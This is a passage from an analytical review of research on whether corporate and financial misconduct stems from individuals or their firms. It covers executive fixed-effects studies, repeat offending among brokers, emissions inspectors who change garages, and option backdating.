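Incompetence doesn't seem to explain the non-financial offenses. Kutter measured ability by how efficiently executives turn a company's resources into revenue, and found that abler executives had slightly more violations. At firms with at least one violation in the period, an increase of one standard deviation in ability was associated with 2.1% more violations and 9.4% higher penalties. One possible reason is that abler executives have more profitable uses for the money that compliance would cost.

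### Finance chiefs and false accounts

A second study in the thesis, which Kutter wrote with Katharina Weiß, compares chief executives with chief financial officers. Its main outcome is whether a company later had to restate a year's accounts because they broke accounting rules, which happened with about 12% of annual accounts between 1995 and 2016.

Either the finance chief or the chief executive could plausibly matter more. The finance chief chooses how to record transactions and prepares the reports, but the chief executive can pressure or replace the finance chief. Among executives who changed companies, adding a separate constant for each chief executive increased adjusted R² by 3.6 percentage points, while adding one for each finance chief increased it by 9.4 points.

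The researchers then looked at irregularities, meaning larger misstatements that were probably intentional. Adding constants for finance chiefs increased adjusted R² by 8.4 points, and the effect of chief executives was no longer statistically significant once the model included finance chiefs. Irregularities affected about 1.5% of annual accounts in the sample of finance chiefs, and the estimated probability of an irregularity was 2 percentage points higher for a finance chief at the upper quartile than for one at the lower quartile. When the outcome was accounting cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, chief executives again had a marginally significant effect, but the effect of finance chiefs was still clearer.

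Obedience to a domineering boss is unlikely to explain all of the finance chiefs' effects. The strictest version of the model included a separate constant for each pairing of chief executive and firm, so a finance chief's effect had to show up under more than one boss or at more than one firm.

The comparison among movers is less even than it looks, however. Bertrand and Schoar kept every year of a firm's data, including years under other executives, while Kutter and Weiß kept only the years in which a mover held the post. Their sample had 234 moving chief executives at 430 firms. If each person led two firms, there were 468 pairings, so most of the firms appear under only one chief executive. At those firms, a constant for the person adds nothing to a constant for the firm. Kutter and Weiß therefore had far less opportunity to detect an effect of chief executives than one of finance chiefs,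 since their sample had 680 finance chiefs at 1,072 firms.

The same sample shows why shares of explained variation need care. Firm effects and the other controls gave an R² of 0.507, and adding constants for chief executives increased it to 0.545, a gain of less than 4 points. Yet the researchers attributed 55% of the 0.545 to chief executives, which is about 30% of all variation. Firm effects and the other controls had already accounted for nearly all of that 30%. For the violations study, Kutter doesn't report the R² without CEO effects, so we can't tell how much the same problem affects its 45%.

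The spell method compares the two jobs more fairly because it uses the same firms and years for both, though it can't separate the effects of people from those of firms. Kutter and Weiß applied it to all 3,105 firms in their data, giving each pairing of executive and firm its own constant. This increased adjusted R² over firm effects alone by 11.7 points for chief executives and 15.8 for finance chiefs. The results support the view that false accounts depend more on the finance chief than on the chief executive, but by a smaller margin than the results for movers imply.

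### Random careers

In *Revisiting managerial “style”*, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) tried to reproduce the results of *Managing with Style* and got generally weaker ones. As a placebo test for this line of research, they then repeated the analysis with managers assigned at random to firms where they had never worked. These managers couldn't have affected the firms' borrowing, so the effects should have vanished, but they were generally as strong as with the real careers.

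A likely reason is that conditions at a company change slowly. Suppose Alder has 4 recorded violations a year for three years and then 10 a year for the next three, because a regulator has opened an office nearby. Whoever runs Alder in the second period has three consecutive years at 3 above the average of 7. The usual F-test treats these years as three independent pieces of evidence about that person, although one event caused all three. Independent ups and downs would partly cancel out, so a three-year average would typically be only 58% as far from the norm as a single year, but Alder's stays the full 3 above it.

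Observing a manager at a second firm gives only a little protection against mistaking chance for a personal effect. Suppose that managers have no effect and that every mover spends three years at each of two firms. If each period is equally likely to be 3 above or 3 below the firm's average, a quarter of movers will be above average both times and get a constant of 3, and another quarter will be below average both times and get −3. Half of all movers will then appear to have a strong personal effect.

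A significant F-test and a large gain in R² are therefore both weak evidence that managers matter. Adjusted R² has the same flaw, because its penalty for extra variables also assumes that the years are independent. The correlation between a manager's residuals at the first and second firms is a better test, since there is no reason to expect one if careers are random. This correlation was the more persuasive part of Bertrand and Schoar's evidence, but it has also been contradicted.

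### Departures that nobody planned

Fee and colleagues concluded that managers do not transfer their styles from one employer to another, and that standard F-tests are the wrong tool for detecting style. Their main evidence is that company policies did not change unusually after managers left because of outside causes. An earlier version of the work, which Small (2011) introduced in *Managers Who Lack Style*, covered 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007. It counted deaths, health problems and, in some of the analysis, ordinary retirements as such departures. It found no significant abnormal change afterward in asset growth, investment, borrowing or profitability.

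If chief executives differ in lasting ways, replacing one should shift the firm's policies by the difference between the old and the new. These shifts could go in either direction, so their average might be zero, but policies should change more than they do in a year without a new chief executive. The typical difference between two executives drawn at random is about 1.4 times the spread of executives' individual effects on policy. If policies don't change more than usual when the chief executive does, that spread is probably small.

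But when a successful chief executive dies, the directors may look for someone who will carry on in the same way. Bertrand and Schoar had pointed out that if a firm's best strategy stays the same and its board chooses well, each manager will continue the style of the last, and no manager effect will be visible even though managers matter. Fee and colleagues also found larger policy changes after other kinds of departure when the board probably had more candidates to choose from. They take this as a sign that leaders do cause change.

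The argument may be weaker for misconduct. Directors can look up how much a candidate's last company borrowed, but they can't easily tell whether the candidate would hide a safety problem. This makes it harder to choose a successor who matches the predecessor in this respect, so an unplanned change of leader might affect misconduct even when it doesn't affect borrowing. This is speculation, since none of these tests of unplanned departures measured misconduct.

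### What the turnover checks answer

Each study in the thesis includes a different check based on how executives left. In the violations study, Kutter looked only at years after a chief executive had died, fallen ill or retired voluntarily, and found that more able successors still had more non-financial violations. This makes it less likely that the link with ability arose because boards fired chief executives to hire a different kind of leader. But Kutter didn't re-estimate the CEO effects for these years, so the check doesn't test the 55.79% estimate.

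In the study of false accounts, Kutter and Weiß re-estimated the effects using firms where executives had died, retired or left at 63 or older. Only 85 effects for chief executives and 69 for finance chiefs remained, but both sets were still statistically significant. This partly answers the objection that boards replaced their executives to change how the company reported its results. However, boards still chose the successors, as the researchers acknowledge, and executives who retire at 63 have sometimes been pushed out.

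The check doesn't address the problem of random careers, because it applies the same kind of test to fewer people. If slow changes at companies can make imaginary managers look important in a large sample, they can do the same in a small one.

The size of the estimates suggests this concern is real. In the restricted sample, the estimated probability of a restatement was 54 percentage points higher for a finance chief at the upper quartile than for one at the lower quartile. If a quarter of finance chiefs at similar firms had a probability of 54% or more, they alone would bring the average above 13%, but only 12% of the annual accounts in the sample had been restated. Much of the gap is presumably estimation error. Kutter and Weiß concede that even the effects in their main samples are so large that the executives alone are unlikely to account for them.

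### Complex companies may depend more on their leaders

All of these estimates are averages, and a leader's influence may vary a lot with the type of company. Dessein and Santos (2021), in *Managerial Style and Attention*, developed a mathematical model of when it should be large. A manager with limited attention is responsible for two tasks, such as marketing and operations. Each faces an unpredictable shock, which is also an opportunity to improve. The manager studies the shocks, chooses a strategy for each task and explains it to the staff, who have to carry it out. For each task, the company loses profit in two ways:

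**loss = (strategy − shock)² + β × (strategy − what the staff do)²**

The first term is the loss from a strategy that doesn't fit the circumstances, and the second is the loss from staff not following it. β is how much coordination matters.

When β is high, the manager does best to explain only one new strategy and leave the other task on its standard routine. The new strategy should go to the task with the bigger shock, but the manager can only judge by the shocks he or she perceives. A manager with poor information about a task will rightly discount signs of trouble there. Suppose a marketing expert perceives on average 80% of a shock to marketing but only 20% of a shock to operations. If both shocks are 10, the manager perceives them on average as 8 and 2, and chooses a new strategy for marketing. Because the manager expects this to happen usually, he or she has little reason to study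 operations and learns even less about it. A small initial difference in expertise between two managers can therefore lead to a large difference between their companies.

Dessein and Santos call an environment complex if reducing the uncertainty takes a lot of expertise or attention, and they give start-ups and technology companies as likely examples. In simpler environments the effect reverses, because managers can understand both tasks reasonably well and spend more time on the one they know less well, which makes them more alike. The model also implies that in complex environments even a manager who knows both tasks equally well should concentrate on one, so leaders can have a large influence that nobody could have predicted from their backgrounds.

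The model is about business strategy and doesn't mention misconduct, but the same logic would apply if one of its two tasks were complying with safety rules. A leader who knows a lot about products and little about safety would miss safety warnings and give safety less attention over time, without any dishonest intent. In the data, this leader would look just like a bad apple. It would also mean that averages from large, established companies, which supply most of the evidence above, understate how much depends on the leader of a young technology company. So far this is a prediction from theory, and the size of any such difference is unknown.

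### What survives

Companies' violations and restatements do differ between one leader's years and another's, but the critiques cast doubt on how much of the difference is due to the leader. Based on Kutter's figures, chief executives account for 45% of the variation in violations, which is probably too high by an unknown amount. A placebo test using random careers could narrow this down. If random careers produced a figure of 40% in the same data, the real careers would have added very little, and if they produced 10%, most of the effect would look genuine.

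The evidence that finance chiefs matter more than chief executives is stronger than the evidence for how much either matters. Slow changes at a company inflate the estimates for both jobs, so they are less likely to explain the difference between them. However, finance chiefs change somewhat more often, which may still bias the comparison. Anyone assessing the risk of false accounts has reason to look at the finance chief's record as well as the chief executive's.

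The evidence that executives carry misconduct from one employer to the next is thin. It comes from one study of 149 chief executives and another of 234 chief executives and 680 finance chiefs, usually with only two employers each. More elaborate statistics can't make up for so few moves. Researchers have a much better chance of separating the person's effect from the firm's in occupations where thousands of people change employers and each person has their own disciplinary record.

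## Advisers and inspectors who change employers

Anyone in the United States can look up a stockbroker's past employers, customer disputes and disciplinary record in BrokerCheck, a database run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The records cover about 1.2 million people for the years 2005 to 2015, and about a fifth of them leave their firm each year. The entries name the individual involved, whereas researchers studying executives can only assume that whoever was in charge had something to do with the company's violation.

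### Repeat offenders

Egan and colleagues used all of these records, and call everyone registered with FINRA a financial adviser. A record can contain 23 types of entry, and they counted six as misconduct, including settled customer disputes, dismissals after allegations, and final decisions by regulators or criminal courts. They left out customer complaints that were withdrawn or still pending. A settlement isn't an admission of guilt, so some of these advisers may have done nothing wrong. But the median settlement was $40,000, which is a lot to pay over a baseless complaint.

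In an average year, 0.6% of advisers had a new entry for misconduct, and about 7% had at least one on their record. Of the registered advisers with a record, 27% had two or more entries. If misconduct were random, with the same risk for everyone, the figure would be about 2%, since the researchers could observe advisers for an average of 3.6 years after a first offense and the chance of at least one more entry in that time would be 1 − (1 − 0.006)^3.6.

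The comparison is a little unfair because some advisers never deal with clients and have hardly any opportunity to cheat them, so the share of repeat offenders would exceed 2% even without bad apples. Medical malpractice, which Egan and colleagues use as a contrast, is about as common in a given year but spread much more evenly. More than half of US doctors face a case at some point.

The risk of another offense falls over time but stays above average. In the year after an entry for misconduct, 11% of advisers had another one. The rate was about 4% five years after the original entry and 1.5% nine years after it, still more than twice the average. A second entry after one year may concern the same events as the first, but after nine years this is unlikely.

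### Comparing colleagues

Advisers with a record may reoffend because of who they are or because they work at firms where everyone offends. To find out, Egan and colleagues estimated

**new misconduct = baseline + β × (has a prior record) + qualifications and experience + effect of firm, county and year + chance**

The outcome is 1 if the adviser has a new entry that year and 0 if not, so β is the difference in yearly risk between advisers with and without a record.

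| Advisers compared | β | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All advisers | 0.0240 | 0.006 |
| Advisers with similar qualifications and experience | 0.0227 | 0.007 |
| The same, at the same firm in the same county and year | 0.0190 | 0.092 |

The first β means that the yearly risk is 2.4 percentage points higher for advisers with a record than for the rest. Since about 7% of advisers have a record and the average risk is 0.6%, the yearly risk must be about 2.8% for advisers with a record and 0.4% for the rest. Advisers with a record therefore have about five times the average risk, and more than six times the risk of advisers without one.

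The last row tests whether differences between firms explain this. Suppose an adviser's risk depends only on the firm. Everyone at Alder has a 3% risk each year, and 50 of its 100 advisers have a record. Everyone at Birch has a 0.3% risk, and 5 of its 100 advisers have a record. Across both firms, advisers with a record have an average risk of 2.8% and the others 1.2%, because most of the people with records work at Alder. Within each firm, advisers with and without a record have the same risk.

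In the real data, 79% of the gap remains when colleagues are compared with each other. This is strong evidence against a pure bad-barrel explanation, because people with the same employer, in the same place and year, have very different risks of misconduct, and their past conduct helps predict those risks.

β measures how much people with and without a record differ, so it doesn't show that 79% of misconduct is due to bad apples. If a new bonus scheme added 2 points to the risk of everyone at a firm, the difference between colleagues wouldn't change, so β would stay about the same however much harm the scheme did.

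We can't settle the question with R² either. A prior record multiplies the risk by more than six but explains only 0.6% of the variation, because even past offenders have no new entry in about 97 years out of 100. The rise to 9.2% in the last row is weak evidence of a large role for firms, because the model has a separate constant for every combination of firm, county and year, and that many constants will fit a good deal of random variation.

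Known offenders account for only about a third of new misconduct. If the industry replaced all of them with advisers who had clean records and an ordinary risk of misconduct, its yearly misconduct rate would fall from 0.6% to a little over 0.4%.

### What else could make someone reoffend

Colleagues may differ in lasting ways for reasons other than character. For example, one adviser may sell complicated annuities to retirees while another at the same office serves professional investors. When Egan and colleagues also adjusted for advisers' assets under management, revenue and quality rating, the gap fell to 1.4 percentage points, which is still large compared with an average risk of 0.6%.

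Following people to a new employer doesn't fully separate the effect of the person from the effect of their circumstances. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) notes that much of the money advisers manage follows them when they switch firms. An adviser with trusting, elderly clients may therefore face the same temptation at the new firm. Any resulting misconduct would count as a person effect, even if most people with those clients would have done the same.

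An adviser's immediate boss may also matter. When Kowaleski and colleagues modeled misconduct at branches of advisory firms, the link between past and current misconduct shrank by more than two-thirds once they included a separate constant for each branch supervisor. Perhaps past offenders reoffend mainly under supervisors who let them. But supervisors also influence who works at the branch. Differences between supervisors explained over six times as much of the variation in the hiring and departure of staff with a record as differences between firms did. If a supervisor always employs many past offenders, the supervisor's constant absorbs the offenders' own effect, so the drop alone can't show whether the supervisor or the offenders are responsible.

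### Dismissal and rehiring

Many of the advisers in the regression acquired their record at the firm where they still work. In the year after an offense, 48% leave their firm, compared with 19% of other advisers. Of those who leave, 44% find another job in the industry within a year, not much lower than the 52% for advisers who leave without recent misconduct. Overall, about 21% of offenders join another firm and 27% disappear from the database.

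Firms may have a financial reason to keep offenders. Egan and colleagues roughly calculated that dismissing an adviser who offended in the past year saves the firm about $55,000 in the first year, because the adviser's chance of offending again is about 10 percentage points higher than normal and the average settlement is $550,000. But the offenders whom firms kept brought in about $52,000 a year more than those they dismissed. The researchers call this calculation extremely simple, and it leaves out harm to clients that never leads to a settlement.

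Recent offenders who found a new job joined firms whose yearly misconduct rate was 0.53 percentage points higher than at the firms joined by others who left the same employer in the same year. That difference is nearly as large as the average adviser's yearly risk of misconduct. When a firm closed and all its advisers had to find new jobs, the difference was 0.34 points. Offenders who reoffend after moving have therefore often joined firms where misconduct is more common.

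Firms differ a lot. At the median firm with at least 100 advisers, 5% of advisers had a record of misconduct in 2015, while at Oppenheimer & Co. nearly 20% did. Oppenheimer responded that it had invested significantly in compliance and made changes among its senior leaders, branch managers and advisers. A firm may have a high share only because it hires people who offended elsewhere. However, rates of new misconduct also persist at firms. A firm whose rate was 1 percentage point higher than another's in one year tended to have a rate about a third of a point higher the next year.

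In *Empirical Investigation of the Causes and Effects of Misconduct*, Assadi (2018) tried to separate the influence of the person from that of the firm by estimating both effects for about 10,000 stockbrokers at 3,600 firms. Lasting differences between people explained two to five times as much of the variation in misconduct as lasting differences between firms. Assadi also found that unethical brokers tended to work at ethical firms and ethical brokers at unethical ones, the reverse of what Egan and colleagues found.

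That second result may be a product of the method. The sample has fewer than three brokers per firm, so a firm's estimate depends on very few people, and any error in it pushes the estimates for its brokers the opposite way. This makes it look as if good people gather at bad firms. The same problem makes the ratio of two to five uncertain, although it points in the same direction as the comparison between colleagues.

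### Reoffending under a different regulator

Egan and colleagues treated advisers who disappeared from BrokerCheck as having left the industry. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson showed in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (2022) that many had only changed regulators. Of the 395,887 people who left FINRA's oversight over about a decade, 133,827 were still registered elsewhere to give financial advice or sell financial products. Most became investment advisers under a separate federal regime, and about 50,000 were insurance producers, who sell products such as annuities under state regulation.

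The table shows the share of people with new misconduct each year, split by whether they already had a record of serious misconduct. Serious misconduct excludes customer settlements, which may partly reflect how confusing a product is.

| Current registration | No serious record | Serious record | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current FINRA brokers | 0.36% | 2.00% | 5.6 |
| Former brokers, now investment advisers | 0.25% | 2.32% | 9.3 |
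| Former brokers, now insurance producers | 0.24% | 2.64% | 11.0 |

The gap between people with and without a record thus persists after a change of regulator and, to some extent, of occupation. This supports a lasting person effect. The comparison between colleagues can't provide that support, because many of the offenders in it had never left the job in which they first offended.

The higher rate among insurance producers with a record is harder to interpret. State oversight seems weaker. Producers often sell for several insurance companies, none of which answers for their conduct, and customers have no central website for looking up a producer's past. But former brokers with clean records don't do worse in insurance, as they should if weak oversight tempted everyone. Perhaps weak controls matter mainly for people who are already inclined to offend, which would be the kind of interaction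 between person and situation that Treviño proposed.

But people also choose where to go. The chance that someone holds an insurance registration rises from 22% to 34% after serious misconduct, and among people with misconduct records, those who leave FINRA tend to have more offenses than those who stay. So the former brokers may have been worse to begin with. Some cases that appear after the move may also concern earlier conduct. However, misconduct is probably harder to detect among insurance producers, which would bias the comparison the other way. FINRA keeps jurisdiction over departed brokers for at least two years, and Honigsberg and colleagues found similar trends when they looked only at that period.

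### Inspectors who change garages

The evidence on advisers mostly compares different people at the same firm, but Pierce and Snyder (2008), in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, compared the same people at different firms. They studied vehicle emissions tests in a large northern US state in 2003 and 2004. Private garages carry out the tests and have a reason to be lenient, because customers come back to a garage that passed their car. An inspector can make temporary adjustments to a dirty car or test a cleaner one in its place.

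The data don't show which individual tests were fraudulent. The researchers instead looked for garages and inspectors that passed more cars than the cars' age, model and mileage would predict. Of 14,766 inspectors, 1,104 had worked at more than one garage, and they had carried out about 868,000 tests. The analysis had two steps:

1. Estimate how lenient each garage is, using only tests by other inspectors who worked there. This keeps the movers' own behavior out of the measure.
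2. Give each mover a fixed effect and estimate how much the mover's pass rate changes with the leniency of the garage.

Some garages might pass more cars because their equipment gives lower readings. To allow for this, the researchers compared carbon monoxide readings from nearly new cars, which almost always pass without cheating.

They also ran a placebo test, assigning cars to garages at random. In all 25 runs, the real garages differed more from each other than the imaginary ones did. Their finding that 33% of real garages were more than one standard deviation from the average of the placebo distribution is less persuasive, because in a bell curve about 32% would be anyway.

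The coefficient from the second step was between 0.18 and 0.20. An inspector who moves to a garage with a pass rate 10 percentage points higher will therefore see their own pass rate rise by about 1.8 to 2 points. Inspectors fail about 7% of cars on average, so such a move would eliminate roughly a quarter of an average inspector's failures. A statistical model designed for yes-or-no outcomes gave smaller effects, of 0.11 to 0.14.

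The coefficient would be 1 if inspectors did whatever their new colleagues did, and 0 if they ignored their surroundings. But the measure of a garage's leniency includes the habits of the people who work there, so 0.18 does not mean that conduct is 18% barrel and 82% apple. Suppose one garage passes a share of cars 10 percentage points higher than another, 8 points because it employs lenient people and 2 because of its rules. An inspector who moves there from the other garage and follows the rules completely will raise their pass rate by 2 points. The coefficient is then 0.2, although the rules had their full effect on the newcomer.

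Inspectors adjusted to a new garage almost at once. Its effect was about the same in their first month there as later on, which Pierce and Snyder take as a sign that garages change inspectors' behavior more than their beliefs. They are cautious about ruling out slower changes because their data cover only two years and omit the start of each inspector's first job.

The size of the effect varied a lot among inspectors who moved from one job to another:

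| Group | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Smaller garages | 0.12 |
| Larger garages (more than 1,000 tests in two years) | 0.40 |
| Inspectors with fewer tests | 0.36 |
| Inspectors with more than 1,000 tests in two years | 0.10 |

Larger garages may have more formal rules, or more colleagues nearby to notice what a newcomer does. Busy inspectors may set the norm instead of adapting to it. But measurement error may explain part of both differences. At a small garage, or one where the mover did most of the work, the researchers had few tests by other inspectors from which to estimate the garage's leniency, and errors in that estimate make the coefficient too small. The estimated effect was also nearly twice as large at corporate chains as at independent garages, but that difference was not statistically significant.

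### Did the garages cause the change?

Pierce and Snyder warn that they can't be certain of cause and effect because nobody assigned inspectors to garages at random. A fixed effect for each inspector controls for lasting habits, but not for a change of mind. An inspector who has decided to start passing dirty cars for money may look for a garage where that is normal. The inspector's pass rate would then rise after the move because of a decision made before it.

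A lenient newcomer may also show colleagues how to cheat, which raises the garage's measured leniency and makes the newcomer appear to have adapted to it. This would exaggerate the coefficient. However, the researchers point out that the effect was strongest at large garages and for inspectors who did few tests, where one person is least likely to change how everyone else behaves.

*Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) avoids the problem of self-selected moves by studying mergers between US financial advisory firms, which give advisers new coworkers without a change of job. The researchers compared branches of the same merged firm, so that any change in the firm's policies would affect all of them. Advisers became more likely to commit misconduct if their new coworkers had a record of it. This makes it more plausible that the inspectors' surroundings changed their behavior,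 although it shows the influence of coworkers, not of rules or pay.

People can therefore differ in lasting ways and still respond to where they work. Pierce and Snyder conclude that personal ethics are "persistent but not immutable". An inspector who adapts to each new garage may still consistently pass more cars than colleagues there. So checking an applicant's record and fixing the firm's own incentives are both worthwhile for an employer, and neither can replace the other.

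### From staff to executives

Inspectors mostly have to accept a garage's existing rules and customs. Executives can change the rules, so most of their effect on misconduct comes through other people. Branch supervisors at advisory firms are in between, because they manage staff but answer to headquarters.

Kowaleski and colleagues found that supervisors explained 2.3 times as much of the variation in branch misconduct as firms did. The average branch had a misconduct rate of 1.0%. The gap in misconduct rates between upper-quartile and lower-quartile supervisors was 0.75 percentage points, compared with 0.46 for firms. In the strictest version of the analysis, which allowed each firm's effect to change from year to year, supervisors and firms explained about the same amount of variation.

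The conclusion did not change when the researchers removed half of the supervisors at random, which suggests that the ratio is not high merely because the data contain more supervisors than firms. The researchers also applied the same model to the number of employees at a branch, which headquarters can control more tightly. Supervisors explained less of that number than firms did. If the method exaggerated the role of supervisors in general, it should have done so there too.

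In MIT Sloan's summary of the work, Sutherland said that supervisors are "at least as important as executives or other firm-level factors". The results support this for all firm-level factors combined, but they can't isolate the influence of executives, which is part of the firm effect.

Some of the findings about supervisors probably apply to executives too. Supervisors made the most difference at firms with complex products and distant branches, where headquarters has to leave more to their judgment, and executives usually have even more freedom. Supervisors with a clean record from before their promotion also ran branches with less misconduct, so conduct in a junior job is some indication of how a person will manage others.

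However, a supervisor's effect doesn't come only from character. In 2010, the Series 66, a licensing exam many supervisors take, lost some of its material on ethics and industry rules. Within the same firm and year, branches had less misconduct if their supervisor had taken the older version.

Egan and colleagues found that the yearly misconduct rate was 0.08 to 0.22 percentage points higher at firms where an owner or officer had a record, depending on what else the model took into account. That increase is 14% to 37% of the average adviser's risk. Lax leaders may make their staff lax, but half of the firms had no more than about 10 advisers, and at a small firm the owner may be one of them. If one adviser out of 10 has an extra risk of 2.4 points, the firm's average rises by 0.24 points even if the other nine are unaffected. The estimates give more weight to larger firms, so counting owners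 as advisers probably explains only part of the difference.

The methods are difficult to apply to executives because a company has one chief executive at a time, so there is no colleague in the same job to compare with. Pierce and Snyder's design could even give the wrong answer. If a new chief executive makes the whole staff more lenient, the executive's record will resemble the staff's, and the executive will appear to have adapted to the company. Researchers can tell whether the executive adapted to the company or changed it by checking whether the staff were already lenient when the executive arrived or became so afterward.

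## What happens when a suspect leader arrives or leaves

Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett (2015), in *Suspect CEOs, unethical culture, and corporate misbehavior*, identified chief executives who appeared to have enriched themselves by falsifying the dates on their stock options. They then asked whether these executives' companies also misled investors, and whether that began before or after the executives arrived.

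### Picking out suspects by their stock options

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants the option. Suppose the price is $50 today but was $40 two weeks ago. If the company pretends it granted the options two weeks ago, each one is immediately worth $10, and 100,000 of them are worth $1 million. Shareholders pay for this without knowing it. Some executives also backdated the day they used their options to buy shares. They owed tax on the difference between the option's fixed price and the market price that day, so anyone who planned to keep the shares could save tax by choosing a day when the price was low.

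Backdating stock option grants was easiest before August 2002, when executives could wait weeks or months to report them. Backdating could in principle be legitimate, but the researchers reviewed cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission and concluded that it was often improper.

The study classed a chief executive as suspect if at least 30% of that person's grants and purchases looked backdated, according to the researchers' article for VoxEU. An early draft of the study, *Unethical Executives and Corporate Misbehavior*, counted a date as likely backdated if it was the most favorable day of the month for the executive. About 5% of dates would meet that test by luck, so an honest chief executive with a total of ten grants and purchases would have about a 1% chance of reaching 30%.

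The rule produced 249 suspects between 1992 and 2009, about five times as many as expected by chance. The researchers added 12 people named in enforcement actions or settlements. Roughly a fifth of the 249 may have just been lucky. Including them makes the suspects look more like other executives, so the true difference between backdaters and other executives is probably larger than the estimates below.

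A suspect in this study is only someone with an improbable run of favorable option grant dates. By November 2007, the SEC had brought civil actions over backdating against 26 former executives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stock Options*. Most of the suspects have probably never been accused.

Backdating may also be a sign of a weak board. *Lucky CEOs*, as summarized in PLANSPONSOR's *Study Finds Backdated Options-Corporate Governance Link*, found that suspiciously well-timed grants were more common at companies without a majority of independent directors. A board that doesn't check option dates may not check the accounts either, so a measure meant to identify dishonest leaders also partly reflects poor board oversight.

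### How the suspects' companies behaved

Biggerstaff and colleagues report that 8.82% of companies run by suspects committed fraud, three times the 2.94% rate among companies of similar size in the same industries. With about 240 companies in each group, that would be 21 frauds against 7. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but it rests on few cases, and more than 90% of the suspects' companies had no known fraud.

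Some of the gap may come from closer scrutiny. The Wall Street Journal exposed backdating in 2006, and at the peak the SEC had 160 investigations open. Investigators checking option dates in a company's files may come across other problems they would have missed elsewhere.

The researchers' other measures don't have this weakness, because they come from the accounts that every listed company publishes. Stock analysts forecast each company's earnings per share, and its share price tends to fall if it misses the forecast. A company that keeps meeting forecasts exactly, or beating them by a cent or two, may be adjusting its accounts to do so. Suspects' companies narrowly met or beat quarterly forecasts 14.55% more often than the comparison companies. That is a relative difference, so the gap in percentage points is smaller. In the early draft, which used annual forecasts and included finance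 chiefs, the rates were 37.3% for suspects' companies and 32.5% for the comparison companies.

The researchers also looked at how companies might have reached their targets. Profit includes accruals, meaning items that the company has booked but not yet received or paid in cash, such as a sale to a customer who will pay next year. Some accruals follow naturally from the business. The rest depend more on management's judgment:

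**discretionary accruals = actual accruals − accruals predicted from sales growth and the amount of equipment**

At suspects' companies, discretionary accruals raised profits significantly more in the quarters when the company narrowly met its forecast. An honest company can have good reasons for large discretionary accruals, but it is harder to see why they would be concentrated in those quarters.

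Suspects also bought more companies, especially private ones, and investors reacted less favorably to the purchases. Private companies don't publish accounts, which makes it easier for a buyer to hide awkward figures in the combined accounts. But bold executives may also make more acquisitions, and worse ones, without deceiving anyone.

In the early draft, signs of adjusted accounts were strongest where the suspect was the finance chief. This fits Kutter and Weiß's finding that false accounts depend more on finance chiefs than on chief executives.

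### Before and after the arrival

All of this could arise because lax companies hire lax leaders. The researchers therefore compared each company before and after a suspect arrived, and set the change against the change at similar companies over the same years. Economists call this a difference-in-differences test:

**effect of arrival = (change at the suspect's company) − (change at the comparison company)**

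If a company narrowly reached its forecasts 30% of the time before a suspect leader arrived and 42% afterward, while the comparison company went from 30% to 35%, the estimated effect is 12 − 5 = 7 percentage points. This calculation removes the effects of a company's lasting habits and of events that affect both companies, such as a boom. According to the VoxEU article, the comparison companies had also changed their chief executive, so the upheaval that any new leader brings can't explain the result.

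Both accounting manipulation and acquisitions increased significantly after suspects arrived. The early draft covered 44 arrivals of chief executives and 39 of finance chiefs, with up to three years of data before and after each one, excluding a period around the arrival itself. The estimates imply that a company that would otherwise narrowly reach its quarterly forecasts a third of the time would do so about 47% of the time under a suspect chief executive and 43% under a suspect finance chief.

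Those jumps are big, perhaps too big. In the same draft, companies where only the chief executive was a suspect were no more likely overall than their peers to narrowly reach quarterly forecasts. Either the companies in the arrival test started well below their peers, so some of the rise may be a return to normal, or the 44 arrivals are not typical of the rest.

The published study found the misconduct concentrated among suspect leaders hired from outside the company. Biggerstaff and colleagues had reported in a 2013 working paper that misbehavior rose after a suspect leader arrived from outside, and took this as a sign that the leader changes the company. They suggest outsiders might matter more because a chief executive from outside usually has more freedom to change how things are done, and because a board knows less about an outsider and so is more likely to hire a dishonest one by mistake.

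A third possibility would favor the barrel: a board that already wants rapid growth may hire an outsider to deliver it and relax its supervision at the same time. This test doesn't rule that out. Few people lead two listed companies, so most of the suspect leaders must have been labeled that way because of options at the same company whose accounts the researchers were judging. A board that stopped paying attention around the time it hired someone could therefore have allowed both the backdating and the accounting tricks.

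A simple bad-apple explanation does not easily account for the suspects promoted from within. They also appear to have cheated on their options, but their companies did not show the same pattern. If executives who were dishonest about their own pay were also dishonest about company accounts regardless of circumstances, the pattern should have appeared at these companies too. Perhaps colleagues who knew them kept them in check, which would be another case of person and situation interacting.

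The study is still better evidence of a person effect than a large share of explained variation, because it tests for a change in a predicted direction. An executive whose effects on policy were random would be as likely to improve the accounts as to corrupt them, but the companies changed for the worse in more than one way. I would not conclude more than that from 44 arrivals, even though the published tests are more refined.

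### Scandal-tied executives on other boards

Other companies often take on executives with a scandal in their past, though usually in a smaller role. In *Tainted Executives as Outside Directors*, Baer, Ertimur and Zhang (2023) studied what happens when these executives join another company's board as outside directors, who help supervise the company but don't work there.

*Why Do Companies Appoint Tainted Executives as Outside Directors?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) covers 1,282 chief executives whom shareholders had named in 1,178 class-action lawsuits filed from 2002 to 2017. All the suits ended in a settlement, which isn't an admission of guilt. These executives tended to leave their posts and had trouble finding new ones, but a significant number gained seats on other boards.

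Companies that were less well known or had a greater need for advice appointed more of these directors, which suggests that they were settling for experienced executives whom more attractive companies had passed over. Companies with powerful chief executives or weak supervision did not appoint more of them, which is evidence against the idea that chief executives want such directors because they won't look too closely.

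The researchers also found no evidence of harm. Operating performance improved after the appointments, compared with both earlier years and similar companies, and supervision did not get worse. Ertimur (2017) summarizes an earlier version of the work, which also covered finance chiefs and presidents. In that version, the appointing companies became less likely to face shareholder lawsuits of their own. Kim (2020), in *Hiring “tainted” outside directors on the board*, also found better performance after such appointments, using data from 2011 to 2015.

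When the appointment came within two years of the lawsuit, the share price reaction was about 1 percentage point worse than for other new directors. Ertimur suggests investors were disappointed that the company could not attract someone with both experience and a clean reputation.

These results seem to contradict the backdating study, perhaps because the two groups of leaders had very different amounts of power. A chief executive sets targets, hires the finance chief and decides what the staff hear about the rules, while an outside director is one of several people who meet a few times a year. The companies also generally kept these directors off the committees that choose board members and oversee governance. If leaders influence wrongdoing mainly through their control over staff and incentives, an outside director's influence would be hard to detect.

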